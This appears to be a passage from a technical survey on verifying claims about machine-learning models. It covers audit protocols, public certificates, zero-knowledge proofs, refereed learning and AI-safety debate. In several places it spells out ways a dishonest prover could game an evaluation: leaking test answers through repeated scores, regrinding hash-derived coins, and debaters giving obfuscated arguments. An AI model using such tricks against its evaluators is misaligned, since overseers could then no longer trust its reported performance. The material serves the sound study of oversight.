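The paper's numerical example uses ratings instead of yes-or-no marks. The two judges always agree to within 0.1, so ρ = 0 and γ = 0.1. The gap g is 0.21, which leaves η = 0.01, and the factor g/η² is 2,100. A variant of the protocol counts a difference only if it exceeds γ, so an honest owner's ratings never count against the owner. The variant's factor is (ρ + η)/η², which is 100. According to the paper, the variant needs about twenty times fewer evaluations, up to the constants in the two proofs.

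With those constants, 95% confidence requires about 276,000 evaluations for the original protocol and 35,000 for the variant. A verifier working alone would again need about 74,000, so only the variant would save evaluations here. The original protocol can reduce the number by at most a factor of about 1/g, which is less than 5 in this case, and the looseness of the proof increases it by more than that.

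For yes-or-no marks, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works when the gap is smaller than 2ρ. Suppose the verifier's judge considers insults harmful and medical advice harmless, and each makes up 1% of a model's answers. The owner's judge might consider both harmful or neither harmful, and in either case the two judges disagree on 1% of answers. By the owner's standard, the rate of harmful answers is 2% in the first case and zero in the second. The verifier's own evaluations are the same in both cases, and the owner can send the same messages, so the verifier cannot tell which rate is right.

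This seriously limits audits that rely on human judgment. If judges disagree about a tenth of the answers, the gap must exceed 0.20, so the certificate could not distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 5% from one of 25%. The protocol also takes ρ and γ as given, so the parties need separate evidence that their judges disagree as little as they assume.

In the same month, Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser published *Interactive proofs with noisy data*, in which each party has its own noisy view of the input. The errors are random but persistent, so rereading an entry gives the same wrong value. According to Couteau and colleagues, they show that every property in NC, the class that many processors can check quickly in parallel, has such a proof if the honest prover sees the input without noise and the noise rate is known. Without those conditions, some properties have no such proof, assuming a standard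 cryptographic assumption holds. Couteau and colleagues treat only rates, but their model allows the disagreements to fall anywhere, including where they do the most damage.

### Other claims as rates

Many audit criteria that look more complicated can be computed from a few rates. For example, the share of women whom the diagnostic model flags for treatment is the rate of flagged women among all patients, divided by the rate of women among all patients. Computing this share for two groups takes four rates.

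| Criterion | What the auditor measures | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of right answers | 1 |
| Harmlessness | share of harmful answers | 1 |
| Statistical parity | share of positive answers in each of two groups | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | the same, among people who should get a positive answer | 4 |
| Equalized odds | the same, separately for people who should and should not get one | 8 |
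| Calibration at one score | share of positive cases among those given that score | 2 |
| Average-case robustness | share of inputs where a random change alters the answer | 1 |

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, 70% of the patients given a 70% risk should be ill. The auditor therefore checks that the fraction of all patients who both receive this score and are ill is 0.7 times the fraction who receive it. If the model can give many different scores, the auditor groups them into ranges.

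An auditor can also convert an average rating into how often a question gets a yes. Suppose judges rate each answer from 0 to 10. The auditor draws a random whole number from 1 to 10 with each answer and asks whether the rating is at least that number. An answer rated 7 gets a yes with probability 0.7, so the overall rate of yes is the average rating divided by 10.

To test robustness, the generator produces an input and a slightly changed copy, and the auditor measures how often the model treats the two differently. The negotiating firm could generate pairs of offers that differ only in their reference numbers. But the measured rate describes typical changes. If only one reference number triggered different behaviour, random pairs would almost never include it.

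Verifying claims about small groups takes many more checks and evaluations. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients, and the buyer wants the same gap of 0.02 for the model's accuracy within that group. A difference of 0.02 within the group changes the share of all patients who belong to the group and are diagnosed correctly by only 0.001. Applied to this share, the protocol needs a gap 20 times smaller, which raises the buyer's checks from 299 to about 6,000 and the seller's evaluations from about 74,000 to about 30 million. If a generator can produce members of the group directly, both numbers return to their original levels.

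Some criteria also don't specify how to measure a violation. If a model gives a positive answer to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a positive answer. At 51% and 50%, the difference is the same but the ratio is nearly 1. Couteau and colleagues treat the choice between difference and ratio as a normative one that depends on the audit, and their framework leaves it to the auditor.

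### Limits of the certificate

A certificate based on generated cases applies to the generator's distribution, which may differ from that of real customers. Couteau and colleagues bound the effect of this difference using the total variation distance. A rate is the probability of the set of inputs that get a mark of 1, so if the two distributions are at most τ apart, the rates under them differ by at most τ. With τ = 0.01, a claim that is accurate to within 0.01 on generated cases is accurate to within 0.02 on real ones.

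The protocol does not measure τ, and estimating it may take many real samples, which the generator was meant to avoid. The auditor must choose between a stronger guarantee from real data and a much less demanding check of generated data. Synthetic data also tends to represent small groups poorly, where errors matter most. If a group has probability β under the generator, the bound on the error of a rate in the group is 2τ/(β − τ). For τ = 0.01, this is about 0.04 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 5%, it is 0.50, which is almost no guarantee.

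The certificate also depends on the scoring rule. An accuracy claim is only as reliable as the labels the auditor treats as correct, and a harmlessness claim depends on a procedure for judging harm that both parties fixed before they chose the cases.

Cryptographic certificates have a different weakness. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a model's owner can use one to prove that a secret model reaches a certain accuracy or fairness score on a given test dataset. The proof does not establish how the model performs on other inputs. Couteau and colleagues point out that an owner can influence such a result by choosing the training data, evaluation data and metric. If the verifier draws a sample after the model is finished, the owner no longer controls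 the evaluation data, and the theorem applies to the whole distribution.

As with testing alone, the result holds only if nobody changes the model after the verifier draws the sample. Any later change to the model, the generator or the scoring rule requires a new audit. The verifier of a disclosed policy has a copy of the weights, but a buyer who can only send questions to the seller's servers needs another way to make sure that the same model answers each time.

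## What must stay secret and what can be published

In the spot-check protocol, the buyer hides only which 299 records she will recheck, and only until the seller's marks have arrived. The less a verifier has to hide, the more easily other people can follow, repeat and rely on its check. How much it can publish, and when, depends on how a dishonest prover could use the information.

### What a prover gains by looking early

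To check a seller's claim that no two of a billion accounts share a storage location, the firm picks sixty random locations and asks which account is stored at each. It can announce the locations as soon as it picks them, as long as the seller has already handed over the policy, because seeing them then doesn't help the seller fill an empty one. A seller who saw the locations before handing over the policy could put an account in each of the sixty and leave 50 million others empty.

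When accounts arrive from an unknown distribution, the firm draws an account, tells the seller only its location, and asks which account it drew. The seller must not see this random draw before it answers. If accounts 17 and 18 share a location, a seller that sees each draw can still name the right account and pass every round. After the answer, the firm can reveal the draw so that outsiders can check whether the seller was right. The colour-blind man's coin flip and the positions of hidden test points must also stay secret until the answer and can be published afterwards.

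A verifier needs to keep a sample with known correct answers secret for as long as she wants to use it, and the scores alone can leak those answers. Suppose a buyer holds 738 diagnosed patients, half of them ill. She lets the seller submit as many models as it likes and reports only each model's score. The seller submits 738 models that guess each diagnosis at random. By chance, most score slightly above or below one half. The seller reverses the answers of those that scored below half and lets all 738 models vote on each patient. Each model is now right on about 51.5% of the buyer's patients on average, and the majority vote is right on about 79% of them. On new patients, the combined model is right half the time.

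### Replacing secrecy with order

In a *public-coin* protocol, the verifier sends only its coin flips, as soon as it makes them. In a *private-coin* protocol, it may keep some of them hidden. In 1986, Goldwasser and Sipser proved that when both parties hold the complete input, any private-coin interactive proof can be replaced by a public-coin one with two extra rounds.

Their method turns the claim into one about the size of a set. Suppose neither of two networks of n points has any symmetry, and the prover claims that no relabelling turns one into the other. Each network has n! relabelled versions. If the claim is true, the two networks have 2·n! versions between them. If it is false, they have only n!, because the two sets of versions coincide. The verifier announces a random rule that sorts all possible networks into 4·n! cells, and names one cell at random. The prover must then produce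 a version of either network that falls into that cell, along with the relabelling that leads to it. Such a version exists with probability at least 3/8 if the claim is true, and at most 1/4 if it is false. Repeating the test many times lets the verifier distinguish the two cases reliably.

The prover sees the rule and the cell, but it cannot create additional versions. This openness can make the honest prover's work much harder. In the private-coin protocol it only had to recognize a scrambled network, but now it may have to search through the versions for one that fits the cell, and for 20 points there are more than 10¹⁸ versions.

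The theorem does not fully apply to a verifier that holds samples. The verifier in the example can check that the prover's network belongs to the set, because it has both original networks. But if the set consists of cases that are likely under an unknown distribution, the verifier cannot tell whether a case that the prover names is likely. Chiesa and Gur proved that with hidden coins, a prover can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed for some claims about distributions, but with public coins it can reduce the number at most quadratically. The identity tests in PAC verification, where the verifier sends nothing, already achieve a quadratic reduction. When the prover must name which of two distributions a case came from, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of possible cases, but the test fails if the prover sees the coin.

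### An audit set chosen by lottery

When the order of the steps is all that protects the verifier, outsiders can check the results too. Couteau and colleagues apply this to audits on generated cases. The owner first fixes the generator, the model, the scoring rules, the audit's parameters and a formula that turns a lottery result into a list of seeds. A later lottery draw determines the seeds. Anyone can recompute the list, so nobody has to send it. The owner runs the model once on each case, and any number of auditors can check the owner's claims.

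For the earlier gap of 0.02, one claim takes 73,778 cases. The owner would have to do about 3.7 million evaluations for fifty separate audits, but only 73,778 with the shared set. Each auditor still does 299 evaluations. If the owner publishes its full list of marks, the auditors don't need to contact it.

The same cases can serve several criteria, and the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria. With twenty criteria, the owner needs 133,693 cases to be 95% confident that all the estimates are accurate. It can reuse the model's outputs for every criterion, but a criterion that relies on human judgment requires new judgments.

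Everything that could affect the result has to be settled before the draw. Otherwise, the owner could add 73,778 exceptions to the model, or try a hundred formulas and keep the one whose cases make the model look best. A rule that someone writes after seeing the outputs has the same problem and needs a new draw.

Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery as the source of random numbers, because anyone able to rig one could profit more by using that ability elsewhere. Public services that regularly publish random numbers would also work. Real patient cases can't be generated from random numbers by a formula, so an audit on real cases would need a trusted party to collect and publish the set. Couteau and colleagues consider this a much less reasonable assumption.

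The lottery cannot also pick the 299 cases for rechecking, because the owner could then evaluate only those honestly and invent the other 73,479 marks. Each auditor must choose its cases independently of the other auditors, after the owner has committed to the marks. An owner who falsifies 1% of the marks then has about a 5% chance of going undetected by a single auditor, but will almost certainly be caught by fifty who share their findings.

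Adding auditors does not protect against an unlucky draw, because they all use the same cases. If those cases happen to make the model look better than it is, all fifty auditors reach the same wrong conclusion. Only a larger set of cases reduces this risk, and lowering it from 5% to 0.1% takes about 152,000 cases.

### Certificates for whoever reads them

An audit set of this kind supports claims about rates. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, do something similar for the result of learning. A developer trains a model h once and publishes it with a certificate. Any reader can then check, on a small sample from the reader's own population, whether h meets a stated goal there, such as having a loss within ε of the best in a class. The scheme must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

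- Completeness: if the developer and the reader draw from the same distribution, the honest developer's certificate passes and h meets the goal.
- Universal soundness: whatever distribution the reader has, and whoever wrote the certificate, the reader either rejects or has a model that meets the goal on the reader's distribution.

Ngo and Kim note that universal soundness follows from ordinary soundness. To the reader, an honest developer with data from a different population is another prover who may be wrong.

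Their construction covers algorithms that learn through *statistical queries*, which are requests for the share of cases with some yes-or-no feature, answered to within a tolerance τ. For example, a program building a decision tree to predict an illness might query the share of patients who are over sixty and ill, and the share who are over sixty and healthy, then use the answers to choose its next query. Many common methods, including gradient descent, can work this way. The algorithm is deterministic if the answers so far completely determine its next query.

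For a deterministic algorithm, the certificate is just the list of answers:

1. The developer runs the algorithm on its own data, estimating each answer to within τ/3. It publishes the resulting model and all the answers.
2. The reader reruns the algorithm, using the published answers instead of data. This reproduces every question in turn, and the run must end with the published model.
3. The reader estimates the answers to all the questions from its own examples, also to within τ/3. It rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

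If the certificate passes, every published answer is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the truth in the reader's population. The algorithm could therefore have made the run in step 2 on that population. Since the algorithm reaches its goal whenever the answers it receives are accurate to within τ, h meets the goal on that population.

Suppose one hospital publishes a model with its certificate and a second hospital checks it. If the certificate passes, the result holds for the second hospital's patients, even if they differ from the first hospital's in ways the algorithm's queries did not cover. If it fails, the model may still work well for them. Ngo and Kim's guarantee that an honest certificate will pass applies only when the two populations are the same, and they leave a version that tolerates differences to future work. The hospitals can tolerate some difference by estimating more precisely.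 If both estimate the query answers to within τ/6, which takes four times as many examples, an honest certificate passes even when the true answers differ by up to τ/3.

### Why reading takes less data than learning

The reader knows all the questions before it draws its examples, so it can use the same examples to answer them all, as with the finite class of candidates in the first section. When τ = 0.03, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.01, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the following sample sizes at 95% confidence.

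| Questions k | Reader's examples | Growth of the reader's examples | Growth of √k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 | 2.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 | 4.7 | 1,000 |

The developer's number of examples grows about as fast as √k, because each of its questions may depend on earlier answers from the same data. With the 738 voting models, each random model's score was a fair estimate of its accuracy, but the seller used those scores to build the combined model, so the combined model's score on the same patients was no evidence of its accuracy. The best known methods add noise to the answers or draw each one from a small random part of the data, so that no answer reveals much about particular cases. Steinke and Ullman proved in 2015 that answering k such questions takes on the order of √k examples, under mild conditions.

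That lower bound applies to a method that must handle any sequence of questions. A particular learning algorithm may never ask the harmful questions and may need fewer examples, in which case the reader saves fewer examples than the table suggests. The reader's own bound holds either way, as long as the reader draws its examples after the developer has fixed the certificate. If the reader rejects the certificate and the developer tries again, the reader needs a new sample, because its verdicts could leak information about the old one.

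A million answers take up about a megabyte at one byte each, but the reader also has to rerun the algorithm and evaluate a million questions on its examples. Ngo and Kim show that the number of questions cannot always be small. A verifier that asks B questions can answer them all from on the order of log B/τ² examples. By Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, verifying that a model is nearly the best in a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. With τ close to ε, log B must therefore be at least on the order of √d, so the number of questions grows exponentially in √d. For d = 10,000, the exponent is on the order of 100.

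The bound holds for verifiers that learn about the data only through statistical queries and let the prover see those queries. The bound is weaker when the queries have a finer tolerance, but answering them then takes more examples. It doesn't apply to the identity tests used earlier, which count how often the same outcome repeats within a sample.

Mutreja and Shafer had already studied statistical-query algorithms. In their protocol, the verifier reruns the algorithm and passes each batch of questions to the prover. It accepts a model whose loss is at most ε above the algorithm's average loss. They use the average because the verifier cannot know how well any single run would have gone. The verifier checks the answers with an identity test, which needs on the order of √s/τ² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Here s is the *partition size* of a batch, the number of different patterns of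 answers that a case can produce. Measuring the loss takes about 1/ε² more examples.

Which method needs fewer examples depends on the problem. Twenty questions about unrelated facts divide the cases into about a million patterns, so the identity test needs a multiple of √s ≈ 1,000 examples, whereas Ngo and Kim's reader needs a multiple of log 20 ≈ 3. Mutreja and Shafer give an example that favours their method, in which an investor picks half of a set of items and loses if a randomly drawn item is not among them. With 20,000 items there are 20,000 patterns, so √s is about 141. Ngo and Kim's reader would have to ask about every set the investor could pick, which makes log k about 13,900.

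A reader may also need to keep its data private. A hospital that announces whether a certificate passed reveals a little about the patients in its sample. Ngo and Kim give a version of the check that satisfies *differential privacy*, which limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the chance of any outcome. This version needs almost the same number of examples as the original.

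### Algorithms that flip coins

Many learning algorithms start from random weights or process the data in a random order. Suppose one random start in a thousand leads to a bad model. A dishonest developer who chooses the random numbers could try different starts until it finds a bad one, and every answer in its certificate would still be true. To prevent this, the reader would have to supply the random numbers, which requires the interaction that the certificate was meant to avoid.

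Ngo and Kim divide a randomized algorithm into *epochs*, each of which begins with fresh coins and then runs deterministically. An algorithm that uses chance only for its starting weights has one epoch, and one that draws a new random batch of data at every step has as many epochs as steps. In the interactive version, the reader sends the coins for one epoch and gets the developer's answers before sending the next coins. The developer sees an epoch's coins before answering, so the algorithm has to work even if someone who knows those coins picks the answers within the tolerance. This method cannot certify an algorithm that relies on hiding its coins.

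Since the reader sends only coins, the developer can generate them itself with Fiat and Shamir's 1986 method. The developer applies a public hash function, which turns any text into a string that looks random, to everything it has written so far. The reader recomputes the hash and checks that the coins match. The developer cannot choose its coins directly, but it can keep changing details in its text and recomputing the hash until it gets coins it likes.

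This can greatly increase the chance of successful cheating. If a cheating prover succeeds with a probability of at most γ in the interactive version, uses ℓ epochs and can compute the hash t times, its chance in the published version is at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ,

where C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from t + ℓ. For t equal to a trillion, the factor is about 10¹² with one epoch, 5·10²³ with two and 3·10¹¹³ with ten. Even with one epoch, γ has to be about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the bound at 1%. Ngo and Kim therefore obtain certificates only for algorithms whose number of epochs is a small constant, and suggest redesigning algorithms to use fewer.

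A lottery draw would avoid this loss because the developer cannot rerun it. The developer would have to publish its text for each epoch and wait for the next draw. It would also have to register only one text, since a developer with a thousand registered versions could present the one for which the draw was most favourable.

The proof treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can look up, an idealization known as the *random oracle model*. Cryptographers generally accept such proofs as strong evidence of security, but some artificial schemes are secure in this model and insecure with any real hash function. Certificates for deterministic algorithms need no such assumption and hold against a developer with unlimited computing power.

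### What the owner may keep secret

So far, the verifier has either had a copy of the model or been able to run it. Zero-knowledge proofs let the owner keep the weights private. The owner publishes a *commitment*, a short string that ties the owner to one set of weights without disclosing them, and can then prove that the committed network produces a given output on a given input. A buyer who can only send questions to the seller's servers could use such proofs to check that the same model answers every time. In an audit by lottery, the owner would publish the commitment before the draw.

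*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists proofs of this kind for image classifiers, large language models and training runs. It also cites ZkAudit, a system for auditing private models and training data, and OATH, which certifies that decisions are fair while protecting both the model and the users' data. All of these check a computation that a program can carry out from start to finish.

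Many audits also need something that no program can supply, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory test. Chiesa and colleagues model this outside help as an *oracle*, a function that both sides can query but neither can compute. They prove that no method lets an owner prove every claim that depends on the oracle while hiding the confidential data behind it, even if the verifier may run for much longer than the original computation.

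In their example, a drug company claims to know a molecule that passes all of m tests, and wants to keep its structure secret. The test results form a table with 2ᵐ rows, one per molecule, and m columns, one per test. Each entry is an independent coin flip, where 0 means a pass. There is about a 37% chance that no molecule passes every test. A cheating company can then pick any row, pretend that its entries are all 0, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would. To avoid accepting false claims, the verifier has to look up results in that row, and it then learns which molecule the company means.

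The proof concerns one artificial computation whose test results have no pattern. It therefore rules out a universal method but does not show that any particular audit must leak. Chiesa and colleagues extend the proof to debate, in which two provers argue opposite sides before the verifier.

They also show that the owner can get around this if the oracle digitally signs each answer. The owner can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim. This works for every such computation, assuming only that certain standard hash functions exist, and requires little work from the verifier. In the audit of the diagnostic model, the specialists would sign each diagnosis, and the seller could prove the model's accuracy on the sample without showing the auditor any patient records. The specialists would still see the records, and the auditor would have to trust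 them to sign only honest diagnoses and keep their signing keys safe.

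## Using two provers with opposed interests

A verifier with a single prover has to find any false answers on its own. But a buyer often hears from two sellers competing for the same contract, and each gains by exposing the other's false claims. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a verifier that can question two provers. At least one of them is honest, but the verifier does not know which.

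Cryptographers have studied pairs of opposed provers since 1988, and in 2011 Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used them to check computations that a customer had outsourced to untrusted servers. Those protocols require a fully specified program and an input that the verifier can read. In refereed learning, the verifier must judge models with an enormous number of possible inputs against a ground truth that is hard to look up.

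The verifier has to choose the better of two models, h₀ and h₁. The definition allows a slack factor α of at least 1, an additive error η and an error probability β. Whichever prover is honest, and whatever the other one does, the verifier must pick a model h with

L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

with probability at least 1 − β. This is a narrower question than the one in PAC verification, where the rivals are all the models in a class. The verifier also never has to reject, because an honest prover is always present.

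### Settling one disagreement

Suppose two companies, Arden and Birch, each offer a hospital a model that labels patients as ill or well. The hospital draws a random sample of patients, sends the records to both companies and asks for the true diagnoses. If the companies agree on a patient, the hospital accepts their answer. The first time they disagree, the hospital's own specialists examine that patient, and from then on the hospital uses only the diagnoses of the company that was right.

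In this example with ten patients, Birch reports its own model's outputs as the truth:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | ill | well | ill | ill | well | well | ill | well | ill | well |
| Arden's model | ill | well | ill | well | well | well | ill | well | ill | well |
| Birch's model | ill | ill | ill | ill | well | ill | well | well | ill | well |
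| Arden reports | ill | well | ill | ill | well | well | ill | well | ill | well |
| Birch reports | ill | ill | ill | ill | well | ill | well | well | ill | well |

Birch's diagnoses show no errors for its own model and four for Arden's. The two companies' diagnoses differ on patients 2, 6 and 7. The hospital examines patient 2 and finds her well, so Birch has lied and Arden must be the honest company. Arden's diagnoses show one error for its own model and three for Birch's, so the hospital chooses Arden's. Birch could have avoided being caught only by giving the same true answers as Arden.

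With 3,506 patients, the hospital can be 95% confident of choosing a model whose loss is within 0.05 of the better one's. Working alone, it would have to diagnose all of them. With two companies, it diagnoses at most one, because the honest company's answers show where the other's are false. With a single prover, it would need on the order of 1/g diagnoses for a tolerance gap g, as Couteau and colleagues proved.

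The companies don't need to diagnose every patient either. If both models give a patient the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so that patient doesn't help identify the better model. Suppose Birch's model is wrong more than twice as often as Arden's. Then Arden's is wrong on fewer than a third of the patients on whom the models differ, and 54 such patients are enough to identify the better model with 95% confidence. Detecting a ratio of 1.1 instead of 2 takes 2,643 such patients. If the hospital also tolerates an additive error of 0.001, it needs somewhat more than 54,000 records to find 54 disagreements, but the companies diagnose only those 54 patients.

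### Models that differ on very few inputs

Drawing random inputs until the models disagree takes too long if they almost never do. Suppose each input consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, all combinations are equally likely, and the models differ on 1,000 of the roughly one trillion combinations. The verifier would have to draw about a billion inputs to find one disagreement. It can't rely on the companies to list disagreements, because Birch would choose inputs on which its model is right. Canetti and colleagues therefore give the verifier a way to obtain a random selection of disagreements that neither company can influence.

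It starts with a *certified sum*, which establishes a total over all inputs, such as the number on which the models differ. One company states the total and how much of it comes from each half of the inputs. The other company points to a half whose total is wrong, and the first company splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until one input remains, which the verifier checks.

For example, suppose there are eight inputs and the models differ on inputs 2, 5 and 7. Birch claims that they differ on only two inputs, one among 1–4 and one among 5–8. Arden points to 5–8. Birch has to split its claimed total of one between the two halves of that range, and claims one difference in 5–6 and none in 7–8. Arden points to 7–8, where Birch has to claim that the models agree on both inputs, and then to input 7. The verifier runs both models on input 7, sees that they differ, and rejects Birch's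 total.

The verifier then checks Arden's total in the same way. Birch may steer the process to any input, but all of Arden's totals are true, so the final check succeeds. At least one company's total therefore passes, and any total that passes is correct.

Three splits are enough to narrow eight inputs down to one, and forty are enough for a trillion. With a single seller, the buyer of the diagnostic model had to pick halves at random and needed 299 descents. An honest opponent always points to a half where the seller's claim is wrong, so one descent detects an error of any size, even one affecting a single input in a trillion.

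Once the verifier knows that the models differ on 1,000 inputs, it can draw a *certified sample*. It picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 638, and asks for the 638th input, in a fixed order, on which the models differ. It runs both models on that input to confirm that they differ, and uses a certified sum to confirm that exactly 637 disagreements come before it. Only one input passes both checks. If the inputs are not equally likely, the verifier adds up their probabilities instead of counting them. It picks a random point between zero and the total, and the companies name the input at which the running sum passes that point.

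The verifier repeats this until it has enough disagreements, then gets their true labels from the two companies as before. It ends up with a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's loss, with no additive error. The companies can also answer its questions about the models and about the probabilities of inputs, so the verifier needs only one look-up of its own in total. The communication is on the order of (1 + 1/ε²) times a polynomial in d, the number of bits in an input.

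Canetti and colleagues consider a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. Each check may require making and purifying the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope, so needing only one experiment matters a great deal.

The guarantee is weaker when errors have different sizes. Suppose two models estimate prices and differ on 100 equally likely inputs. The first model is off by $1 on 99 of them, and the second is off by $1,000 on the other one. Both are otherwise exact. A uniform random sample of 20 disagreements misses the $1,000 error 82% of the time, and the second model then looks better. The verifier therefore samples inputs in proportion to how far apart the two models' outputs are, so each draw has a 91% chance of picking the input with the $1,000 error. It then computes each model's share of their combined error on each sampled input and chooses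 the model with the smaller average share.

This method guarantees a loss at most 3 + ε times that of the better model. If one model's loss is more than 3 + ε times the other's, their outputs must differ on average by more than 2 + ε times the better model's loss. The better model's average share of the error is then below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than one half.

### What the verifier and the provers must be able to do

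The verifier needs to be able to look up the true label of any input it chooses and the probability of any input. If it lacks either ability, it needs on the order of 1/η samples for an additive error η, so it can't reduce η to zero.

Suppose two models differ only on one input, which has probability η, and one of the models is always right. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were always right, so the two provers name the same input and give it opposite labels. A verifier that can look up the input's correct label can immediately tell which prover is honest, but one that only receives random labelled examples has to wait for that input to appear. Similarly, suppose each model is wrong on a different input, and only one of these inputs ever occurs, with low probability. The provers can disagree about which one it is, and a verifier that cannot look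 up probabilities has to wait for it to appear.

The hospital can use the simple protocol, because its specialists only have to examine a patient in its sample. It cannot use the protocol for rare disagreements, because nobody can diagnose an invented patient or look up how likely a particular record is.

The honest prover may need far more resources than the verifier. If it can only run the models, it may have to try on the order of 2ᵈ inputs to find where they differ. It can face the same problem even with the models' full descriptions. Canetti and colleagues prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a certain kind of formula true, which computer scientists generally assume takes exponential time.

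Any such formula can be turned into two models. The first outputs 1 if the formula is true and its first variable is "yes", and the second outputs 1 if the formula is true and its first variable is "no". A coin flip decides which model counts as the truth. If some setting makes the formula true, the models differ, and only the one chosen by the coin has zero loss. A verifier that guarantees any fixed slack factor, with no additive error, must choose that model at least two thirds of the time. If no setting makes the formula true, both models always output 0, and the verifier matches the coin only half the time. Running the protocol repeatedly would therefore solve 3SAT, so the provers or the verifier must take about as long as it takes to solve 3SAT.

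Provers can be efficient if the models have a helpful structure, such as when each model depends on at most j of the d facts and the provers know which ones. The provers then need time on the order of 2²ʲ times a polynomial in d, and the verifier's time does not grow with j. A verifier working alone would need on the order of 2ʲ queries. For j = 15, that is about 33,000 queries, while each prover would have to examine about a billion combinations.

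### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar use of two AI systems. The systems argue for opposite answers to a question too complex for a person to check, and a person judges the debate. The person's judgment replaces the truth that the hospital's specialists looked up.

The second prover matters more here than in earlier protocols. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the main theorems about what a single prover can prove to a weak verifier are false once the computation depends on a source of answers that nobody can describe mathematically. If a conclusion depends on every one of a thousand human judgments, a verifier with one prover has to check them all, whereas a second, opposing prover can point to the false one.

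The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In the 2023 paper, an honest debater must be able to win in time polynomial in the size of the problem, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. In the paper's example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, a person would read only a fixed number of sentences.

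This version depends on *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. This prevents a debater from changing its account of earlier steps to suit the challenge.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgments as random. Suppose a model summarizes the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. The model must state the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 3/4. If its opponent objects, several people judge the study, and the objection fails if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

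Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If every probability shifts by at most 0.01, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most 0.01·K. The number of human judgments grows as K², so for an argument of 10,000 steps the method saves work only if K is well below 100. With the constants in the paper's protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

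The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately on any question, and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. People take part only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first model's answer unless the second objects.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step is impractical for long arguments. In a *recursive* debate, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims, and her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. This resembles the certified sum, but there the honest company can compute which half is wrong. In a debate, Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without being able to tell which step fails. Alice may not know either, just as a programmer who writes a whole task as one enormous function can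 be sure it contains bugs without knowing where. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and colleagues encountered in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw in her argument. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she cannot locate the flaw in her own argument, she cannot tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong. The theorem states that Bob can always find estimates that look right to her, using computation comparable to hers, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing on average.

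An honest Alice wins only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and they all do. If Bob gives each step a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.37, even though each estimate is off by at most 0.01. Alice then has no clear error to point to. A conclusion can survive such small errors if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to hold.

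The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe mistake, and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the preprint's definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it and became co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version.

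In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the work but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. She also noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

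Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot counter.

### When neither prover is honest

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that it may be unrealistic to expect two models of equal ability, suitable incentives to argue, and at least one truthful side, all of which debate requires. The same objection applies to refereed learning. If Arden also lies in the ten-patient example, the hospital may check patient 2, find Arden right, and then accept Arden's false diagnoses for other patients.

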